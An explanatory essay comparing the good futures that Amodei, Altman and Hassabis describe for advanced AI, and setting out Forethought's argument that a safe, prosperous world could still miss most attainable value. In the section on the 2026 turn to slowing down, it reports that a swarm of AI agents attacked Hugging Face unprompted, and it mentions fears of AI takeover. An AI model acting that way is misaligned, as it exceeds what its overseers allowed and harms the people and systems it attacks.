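# AI lab leaders' visions of a good future, and the argument that flourishing takes deliberate work

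## What good future do Amodei, Altman and Hassabis describe?

The heads of three leading AI companies have each publicly described a good future that advanced AI could bring. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His work on AlphaFold won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. All three expect AI to cure diseases and make the world far richer within a few decades at most. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue that such a world could be safe and rich and still miss most of the good it could have achieved. These researchers, chiefly the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, think people have to work deliberately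 for a flourishing future.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Safety here means avoiding catastrophe from AI, whether the AI escapes human control or people misuse it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Existential security is a lasting state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is very low.

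The company heads do not use "AGI" in quite the same way. In the blog post *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Hassabis set a harder test in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview with Perrigo (2025). He asked whether the AI could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein had to work with. Amodei dislikes the term and uses "powerful AI" instead.

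### Amodei's compressed century

Of the three, only Amodei has worked out his vision in detail. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, assuming everything goes right. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment and people. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

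To estimate how much such a country would change, and how fast, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. If an air force has run out of planes, for example, the marginal return to more pilots is zero until it gets more planes. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. These "marginal returns to intelligence" depend on five factors that can limit progress on a task however intelligent the AI is.

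- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a brilliant experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or very complex, so that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
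- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to be the main constraint on progress at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them later, though not around physical laws. For example, an AI might learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or improve the system of clinical trials.

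Biology is the case Amodei argues most fully. He says powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than just a tool for analysing data. He also claims that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of them are tools or techniques. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease.

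Amodei thinks more intelligence would produce such discoveries faster. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lucky search. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Small projects produced a good share of the discoveries, so money does not seem to be the main constraint. And since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI copies could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the current rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

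That multiplication assumes, as Amodei believes, that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the big discoveries. If they instead drove exactly half of progress and the other half kept its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and five to ten years would yield about 28 to 55 years of progress. The point about repeat discoverers is also weaker than it looks, because a successful laboratory attracts money and good students, which makes its next discovery more likely. Amodei offers the tenfold figure as an informed guess, and it is best read as one.

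Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. The second case is at least as fast on average, so he is objecting to the short timeframe rather than the speed. An animal experiment can take months, some discoveries need earlier ones as tools, and researchers rarely get a design right the first time. A single year therefore allows very few rounds of trial and error. Over ten years, AI could go through many rounds and run a great number of projects in parallel within each.

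Amodei expects clinical trials to delay each really effective drug by about a year, which a ten-year transformation could absorb. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit of a few extra months of life. Drugs with large effects are approved faster, as when regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. His estimate therefore depends on AI finding drugs with large effects, and his only support for that is the argument about discoveries.

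If the argument holds, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most genetic disease. His boldest guess is a human lifespan of 150 years. He argues that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. He concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, which accounted for most of that gain. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. Researchers might be unable to confirm a success within his ten years, because they would have to wait to see how long people live.

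Amodei assumes the same speed-up for research on the mind. He guesses that most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, will become curable or preventable, and that people will also get help with everyday troubles such as poor focus or a quick temper. Moments of joy, insight or calm could make up more of ordinary life.

He is less confident about poverty, where human constraints such as corruption and weak institutions matter more. He starts from the gap in output per person, which is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He suggests that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the economy is 20% annual growth in the developing world. Half of that would come from using AI to make better economic decisions, as East Asian economies have already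 grown by about 10% a year, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. Even on his own numbers, ten years is more realistic than five, because 20% growth turns $2,000 into about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before any allowance for population growth.

Amodei is even less hopeful about peace and government, and he gives no numbers for them. He sees no strong reason why AI would favour democracy the way it favours health, since better surveillance and propaganda help autocrats. In the good outcome he describes, democracies lead in AI and win other countries over by sharing its benefits. Within democracies, he thinks AI could make courts more impartial and help people get the public services they are already legally entitled to.

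Amodei says least about work and meaning, because he has no clear answers. He expects people to find meaning mainly in relationships and in hard projects they choose for themselves, even if an AI could do the projects better. Paid work is the harder problem. Humans may keep a useful role for a while, but he expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense. A universal basic income might be a small part of its replacement. Despite these uncertainties, he thinks ordinary intuitions about fairness and autonomy already lead humanity towards roughly the kind of world he describes.

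### Altman's shared prosperity

Altman (2024) published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, a few weeks before Amodei's much longer essay. He expects that each person will eventually have a team of AI experts, and that children will have tutors for any subject, in any language and at any pace. Prosperity would spread so widely that everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now, though he grants that wealth alone does not make people happy. Fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would in time become commonplace.

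Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though he said it could take longer. Counted from the date of his essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. Morris (2024) reported the phrase to business readers the day after the essay appeared, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*.

Altman's essay does not explain how a capable AI would fix the climate or complete physics. He argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, works and improves predictably with scale, and that researchers will solve the remaining problems. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted this confidence with the AI of the day, which made things up, behaved unpredictably and was expensive to run. Models have improved greatly since then, but better models do not make up for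 the essay's failure to explain how a capable model would lead to a given benefit.

Altman was less sure in 2021 that prosperity would reach everyone. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, he warned that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt, and proposed taxing companies and land to share the gains.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman estimates that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by about the same amount. But he also estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of each further increase in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He imagines a world that has cured all diseases, and thinks that perhaps within a decade everyone will be able to accomplish more than the most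 impactful person can today.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman added dates: systems that reach novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He also made the future sound more familiar. He wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that the changes will feel manageable to those who live through them. By September he was writing about the supply of computing power. He said ten gigawatts might let AI either work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and he wanted a factory that could add a gigawatt every week so that nobody had to choose between the two.

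### Hassabis's radical abundance

Hassabis has set out his vision mostly in interviews. By 2022 he was calling it "radical abundance", a world in which AGI has removed most material scarcity. When Perrigo pressed him in April 2025 to say what the phrase meant, he began with energy. If AI helps to achieve nuclear fusion, much better batteries or new superconductors, he said, energy would become clean and cost almost nothing. That would make it affordable to desalinate seawater, which would end water shortages, and to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rocket fuel would open space to asteroid mining. He argued that humanity would then no longer live in a zero-sum world, where one side's gain in resources is another's loss.

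Hassabis calls a problem a "root-node problem" if solving it opens the way to solving many others. His main example is protein folding. Decades of laboratory work had determined about 150,000 protein structures, he said in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published. AlphaFold then predicted about 200 million, which DeepMind released for free. About three million researchers in 190 countries now use them, for work ranging from neglected diseases to hardier crops.

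The argument about energy is less secure than the protein example. Building a desalination plant or an asteroid mine still takes capital, materials and time even when energy is free, and Hassabis allowed decades for the infrastructure in space. Perrigo objected that land stays finite and that somebody would own the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. He claimed, more narrowly, that abundance removes one major source of conflict and inequality.

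Hassabis has been as bold as Amodei about disease. In 2025 he thought AI might cure all diseases in ten years or a little more. He also spoke of a world of "maximum human flourishing" but did not say what the maximum would consist of. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports his February 2026 forecast of a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with personalised medicine, new energy sources and eventually travel to the stars. At Stanford, Hassabis said it would take 10, 20 or 30 years to reach the stars and use the resources of the solar system. He expected AGI in about 2030 and estimated that its effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and happen ten times as fast.

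| | Benefits named | Time span | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most physical and mental illness, lifespan of 150, rapid growth in poor countries, stronger democracy | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Long essay with mechanisms, limits and many numbers |
| Altman | Personal AI teams and tutors, shared prosperity, a fixed climate, space colonies | Superintelligence perhaps in "a few thousand days"; abundance in the 2030s | Short essays, little on mechanism |
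| Hassabis | Cures for perhaps all disease, nearly free clean energy, plentiful water, resources from space | 10 to 15 years for a golden era; up to 30 for space | Interviews, with one worked chain from energy to space |

### The forecasts in December 2026

Amodei listed the ability to prove unsolved theorems among the marks of powerful AI, and AI now has it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had that month proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that he was pretty sure AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. He would not count even that as AGI,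 because to pass his test AI must also come up with a conjecture worth proving. Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 has come true, at least in mathematics. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he saw only a "glimmer" of new science in GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and thought GPT-6 might actually produce it.

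The medical results Hassabis could cite in 2026 were at a much earlier stage. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out to turn AlphaFold into a method for finding drugs, had about 17 drug programmes in February. Some of its cancer drugs were in very early preclinical tests, before any human takes the drug. In *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis told Fortune that he hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of the year if those tests succeeded. In the Stanford conversation, he said that there should be 20 AlphaFolds and that the field had to stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

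Amodei's framework predicts this order of events. A proof needs no cell cultures, animals or patients, so more intelligence produces results in mathematics almost at once, while results in medicine have to wait for experiments and trials. For the same reason, the theorems are poor evidence for his tenfold speed-up in biology, which only biological research can confirm. If powerful AI arrives in 2026, the earliest year he named, his compressed century would end between 2031 and 2036. Hassabis's golden era, which he put 10 to 15 years away in February 2026, would begin between 2036 and 2041.

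## Do they think capability and safety are enough to bring it about?

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis don't quite believe that a good future will follow once AI is capable and safe, though that is one common reading of them. All three add conditions, Amodei the most. These conditions mostly concern who controls AI and who shares in its benefits, and they say much less about what people should aim for after that.

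### Amodei's conditions

The best evidence for the common reading, that lab leaders think capability and safety are enough, comes at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei writes that the risks of AI are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He says Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits because he thinks effort makes more difference to the risks. In his view, powerful market forces make many of the benefits seem inevitable unless the risks prevent them, while the size of the risks depends much more on what people do.

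This is an argument about where effort has the most effect, not a claim that safe AI and the market will do the rest. Amodei limits it to "many (not all)" of the benefits, but even that may be too strong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop toward profitable uses, and regulation changes which uses are profitable. For example, the market might never deliver a treatment for people who can pay almost nothing.

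Later in the essay, Amodei describes several good outcomes that he does not expect to follow automatically, the clearest being democracy. He sees "no strong reason" for AI to favour it and calls its triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, expand its computing power quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment that makes them. This would give it a clear, though perhaps temporary, lead in powerful AI. The coalition would use the lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the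 offer than competing. Amodei calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The strategy works only if the coalition stays ahead for long enough and its members stay democratic while they hold overwhelming military power. Amodei addresses the second condition in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He warns that AI weapons and surveillance need very few people to run them, so a democratic government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether.

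Amodei also says that the 20% annual growth he hopes for in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that it would be a terrible moral failure if rich countries raced ahead while AI did little for the rest. He worries that people who distrust AI will refuse its benefits and fall further behind, but he does not think it would be ethical to force them to accept it.

The replacement for an economy built on paid work would also need to be designed. Besides a basic income, he imagines an economy of AI systems that give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with those judgments based ultimately on human values. He admits that every such scheme has many possible problems and that some outcomes would be exploitative.

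Even in medicine, where Amodei is most confident, he does not think capability and safety are enough to deliver cures on the timescale he predicts. By June 2026 he had added the condition that governments reform drug regulation first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Without reform, a surge of new drugs would overwhelm that process. He wants regulators to decide now, for example, under what conditions they would accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests.

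### Altman's chips and Hassabis's abundance

Altman's main condition is enough physical infrastructure. In a passage of *The Intelligence Age* that Axios quoted, he warned that without it AI would be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and "mostly a tool for rich people". Running AI takes chips and electricity. If their supply falls behind demand, the price of AI rises and the richest buyers get most of it. His solution is to build so much computing power that AI becomes cheap for everyone. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) suggested that people might eventually consider access to AI a human right.

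Cheap computing power would not be enough for fair distribution. Fast Company Middle East objected that AI seems more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to use it. If a company replaces its staff with cheap AI, its owners gain, but its former staff may not, even if they can use AI cheaply themselves. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the condition because it sells access to AI and wants more data centres, although that does not make the condition wrong.

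Altman recognises part of this problem. The Decoder reported that he has warned of an imbalance between capital and labour and suggested giving everyone a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power. This adds to his older proposal to tax companies and land.

Of the three, Altman still comes closest to the common reading. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could theoretically have anything else, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). This makes governance a condition, but he mentions it only in a three-word parenthesis. According to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, he ended the essay with two tasks: to align AI with humanity's long-term values, and to make superintelligence widely available. The first task is larger than safety, because it requires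 finding out what those values are. By March 2026 he was predicting "a painful adjustment" and "very intense and uncomfortable debates" over how to reshape society, as Fortune (2026) reported. He did not say how he thought those debates should be resolved.

Hassabis forecasts radical abundance "if everything goes well", which is a broad condition. He has called for philosophers and social scientists to help think through what AGI will mean, which suggests he does not expect engineers to settle the question. His main contribution to it is the hope that abundance will end zero-sum thinking.

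One objection is that people will fight over how to share the new goods. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, sets out the conditions under which abundance could prevent this. Each side has to care more about how much it has than about whether it has more than its rivals, and extra resources have to matter less to it as it gets richer. Power also has to stay spread out enough that nobody can impose an outcome. Even then, the sides could scramble for position one last time before the abundance arrives.

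Positional goods, such as high status, are a further difficulty because their value depends on other people not having them. Even if AI made everyone ten times richer, there would still be only one top position.

Abundance reduces the temptation to seize others' wealth only if the benefit of doubling a country's wealth shrinks as the country gets richer. If doubling always brought the same benefit, each extra dollar would still be worth less than the one before, but a country with half the world's wealth would gain as much from seizing the other half in a rich world as in a poor one. A shrinking benefit seems plausible for food and medicine, but much less so for military power.

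### The turn to slowing down in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, is the best single source on whether Amodei thinks safety is enough. In it, he asks what would worry a national security adviser if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027. Three of his five answers concern safety: the AI could turn on humanity, terrorists could use it to cause mass destruction, or a government or company could use it to seize power. The other two cover what could still go wrong if those dangers are set aside.

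Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he worries more broadly about the concentration of wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei thinks democracy depends on ordinary people being necessary to the economy, so they could lose their political influence if they were no longer needed.

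Amodei's last category covers indirect effects. In one example, an AI watches everything a person does and tells them what to do and say at every moment. The person lives a "good" life, but without freedom or pride in what they achieve. Amodei counts this as a bad outcome even though nobody has lost control of the AI or used it as a weapon, which suggests he doesn't think safety and wealth are enough.

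His remedies are weaker than his diagnosis. He proposes progressive taxes, philanthropy and better data on jobs, and says these mainly gain time. After that he hopes people can use AI itself to restructure markets and anticipate the indirect problems, though he says this is not guaranteed. This hope is better evidence for the common reading than the line about risks standing in the way, because it implies that capable, trustworthy AI would help to solve most of what remains. But even if an AI were very good at working out how to reach a goal, people would still have to choose the goal or decide to let the AI choose it.

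In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is ultimately more important than their need for income, and that it depends on "what constitutes the good life". He thinks society as a whole has to work out what a good life is, and that policy cannot do so directly. Policy can slow job losses and support people's incomes while they think about it.

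In January Amodei had also called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind within eight months, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

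The change was smaller than it sounds. In January he had already wanted democracies to use their lead over China to build AI more carefully, and in September he still thought they could slow down only as much as that lead allowed. Each month of slowdown would therefore take a month off the lead that the entente strategy relied on to win other countries over.

Altman and Hassabis backed the call within nine hours, on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and that Hassabis called the direction correct, with details to work through. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, or rules shaped to suit themselves, and dared them to slow down without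 waiting for the government.

Neither endorsement mentioned what the world should do with the extra time beyond making AI safer. Amodei briefly did, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. His September essay describes the good future in a single sentence, which lists cures, abundance and a renaissance of democracy.

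That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the call into five principles for legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. All five are about avoiding harm. The essay mentions AI's benefits only in its introduction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job.

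Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate for safety. Two weeks is also too short for a society to work out what constitutes the good life.

### Do the lists of benefits amount to a vision?

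MacAskill criticised the leaders directly in January 2026, in a note to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*. He lists the benefits they name, such as cures, prosperity and excellent education, and calls them "a far cry from a complete positive vision". He argues that AGI will transform society, whereas the lists describe today's world with richer and healthier people. He thinks the change will be too large and fast for people to muddle through, and that without a vision they would get whatever markets and rivalry between states happened to produce.

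MacAskill also rejects solving the most urgent problems one by one, because people would not know which to put first. For example, they would not know whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom, security and a better ability to cooperate. The three leaders faced almost exactly this choice in September and chose to slow down. They did not need a picture of the best society to do it, which is some evidence against MacAskill's view in cases where the danger is plain. Such a picture would be more useful in deciding how long to slow down, since that depends on what people want the time for and how they weigh it against delayed cures.

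*Mapping Positive Visions* makes a similar criticism of what it calls the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, and places most leaders of frontier AI companies within it. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, the consensus skips three hard questions:

- how people will share positional goods, which stay scarce under abundance
- whether AI could really fix the obvious problems and leave the rest of life alone
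- who will hold power afterwards

This fits Hassabis well and Altman fairly well. It is less fair to Amodei, who has written at length about power and spends much of his January essay on how AI could disrupt the rest of life. MacAskill's note, too, cites only *Machines of Loving Grace* for Amodei's views. The survey also finds that positive visions tend to describe a destination and skip the dangerous period before it. By late 2026 Amodei had instead written a detailed plan for the dangerous period and only one sentence on the destination.

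In 2024, Amodei kept his scope modest, writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He left out mind uploading and space exploration because he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He also dislikes it when heads of AI companies talk like prophets "leading their people to salvation", and thinks it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own.

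That last reason is a good one, because a complete plan for humanity from the head of an AI company would be more worrying than a list of cures. MacAskill shares some of this caution. He rejects blueprints for an ideal society and proposes only an intermediate state, viatopia, from which people could find their way to a very good future.

These reasons do not cover everything, however. In the same essay Amodei wrote that people need an inspiring vision and "not just a plan to fight fires", but his essays of September and November 2026 are mostly that kind of plan. He also cannot set aside longer-term questions by citing the ten-year horizon, because his political hopes extend well past it. He wants democracies to turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage, and an "eternal 1991" would settle who sets the terms for much longer than ten years.

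## Why does Forethought think a safe and rich world could still fall far short?

Forethought's researchers think that even if everything Amodei hopes for came about, the future could still be only a small fraction as good as people could have made it. Forethought is a non-profit in Oxford that MacAskill founded with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. It describes its aim as "really good futures, not just avoiding catastrophe".

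The fullest statement of the case is Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of five essays and a supplement. In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one people could realistically reach. In the supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell ask how much is at stake.

### Surviving and Flourishing

The supplement treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of getting through this century without an event that fixes the future's value at almost nothing. Human extinction would be such an event, and so would a takeover by an AI with worthless goals, even if the AI let people live. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

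In MacAskill's example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible future's. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Keeping the risk the same but making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future given survival | Ratio |
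|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

With S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). It is 1 when the two are equal and below 1 when Surviving is lower. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill acknowledges that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely. He cites lower estimates, with the forecasting site Metaculus putting the risk of extinction at about 4% and the philosopher Toby Ord putting all existential risk this century at 16%. With Ord's figure and Flourishing at 10%, the ratio is about 47.

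The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems but doesn't measure how much anyone could do about either. It also depends on where Surviving ends and Flourishing begins. Forethought counts a future as lost only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, so an AI takeover that left 1% of the value would count as survival and lower Flourishing. Some of the 72 points might then come from ordinary work on AI safety. Forethought acknowledges in the supplement that the dividing line is awkward, but could not find a better one.

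### Measuring the value of a future

Forethought measures Flourishing on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, so a future with a Flourishing of 10% has a tenth of the value of the best feasible one. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, which means a well-informed forecaster would expect only one future in 10,000 to go better.

Gambles define the values between extinction, at 0, and the best feasible future, at 1. If getting some future for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, that future has a value of 0.3. A mostly-great future has a value above 0.5, which makes it better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future with a value above 0.9 is near-best, or a eutopia. Crossing 0.5 adds no extra value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going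 from 0.45 to 0.55.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this definition has an uncomfortable result. If they are right about how narrow the target is, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. They do not say anyone should take such a gamble. A person can think one prospect is better than another and still think it very wrong to risk everybody's lives for it.

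### The common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the scale to a world they call the common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

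The common-sense utopia is more ambitious than the world Amodei hopes for, where poorer countries would not yet have fully caught up and democracies would still need military strength to hold off autocracies. If even that utopia misses most of what is possible, Amodei's world probably does too.

Amodei, however, compares the world he envisions with today's, and Forethought does not deny that it would be an enormous improvement. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Moorhouse warned readers not to picture a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow. Such a future might be today's world with all harm and pain removed. He wrote that the joy, freedom and discovery in a common-sense utopia would be real and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far. MacAskill compares such a utopia to Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where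 everyone stayed young and ate as much as they liked. Medieval peasants would probably think people in rich countries already live there, yet those countries are far from perfect.

Most people would probably say that the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the world can get. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of their essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse share some of that intuition. They strongly prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. But this preference only commits them to thinking that the common-sense utopia is more than a tenth as good as the best future. To show that it is mostly-great, someone would have to judge it better than an even gamble between the best future and extinction, and for reasons other than a dislike of gambling with people's lives.

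### Flaws that people might not notice

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a rich and contented society could still be making a serious moral mistake. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Even the victims often did not see these practices as wrong. The practices came from people's beliefs rather than from scarcity, so more wealth would not necessarily have ended them. Factory farming may be a present-day case. It gives tens of billions of animals a year miserable lives, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

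Digital minds could present the same problem on a larger scale, because they might come to far outnumber biological beings. If people own digital minds like software, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, and switching them off might amount to mass death. But if digital minds get full rights, they could multiply quickly and soon hold most of the votes, which would be a disaster if there is something especially important about human values.

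The best population size depends on which theory of population ethics is true. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, each person adds their wellbeing minus some threshold, so a life below the threshold reduces the total. Suppose one world has a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each, and another has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, the first world is better, with a value of two trillion against one trillion. With a critical level of 3, however, the first world is worth minus one trillion and the second plus 970 billion. A society that followed the wrong theory could therefore miss out on nearly all the value it could have had, even if all its members were glad to be alive.

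People might also be wrong about what wellbeing is. It could consist of good experiences, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods that includes friendship and knowledge. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, since health, money and education improve wellbeing under all of them. But an advanced civilisation could create minds that live in constant bliss without friends, knowledge or freedom. That future might be close to ideal if experience is all that matters, but it would lose almost everything of value if wellbeing depends on the list of goods.

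This is a problem for Amodei's belief that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead to roughly one good world. Those intuitions are a good guide to whether children should die of preventable diseases, but they don't settle how many minds should exist or what kinds.

The last main flaw concerns space. Whoever first settles other star systems might keep them for good, because a settled system may be easier to defend than to attack. If the first to arrive can claim everything, a tiny group could end up with almost all the resources there will ever be. Dividing the resources equally would give many of them to people who would waste them or use them to do harm. Leaving most of space untouched would please some environmentalists, but on views that favour filling barren planets with flourishing lives, it would forgo most of the possible value.

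These examples show that the stakes are high if people choose wrongly. They don't show whether people will, which MacAskill and Moorhouse leave to another essay.

### Value as a product

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent world. They score a future from 0 to 1 on several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores to get its overall value. In an example that is not theirs, a future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only 0.08.

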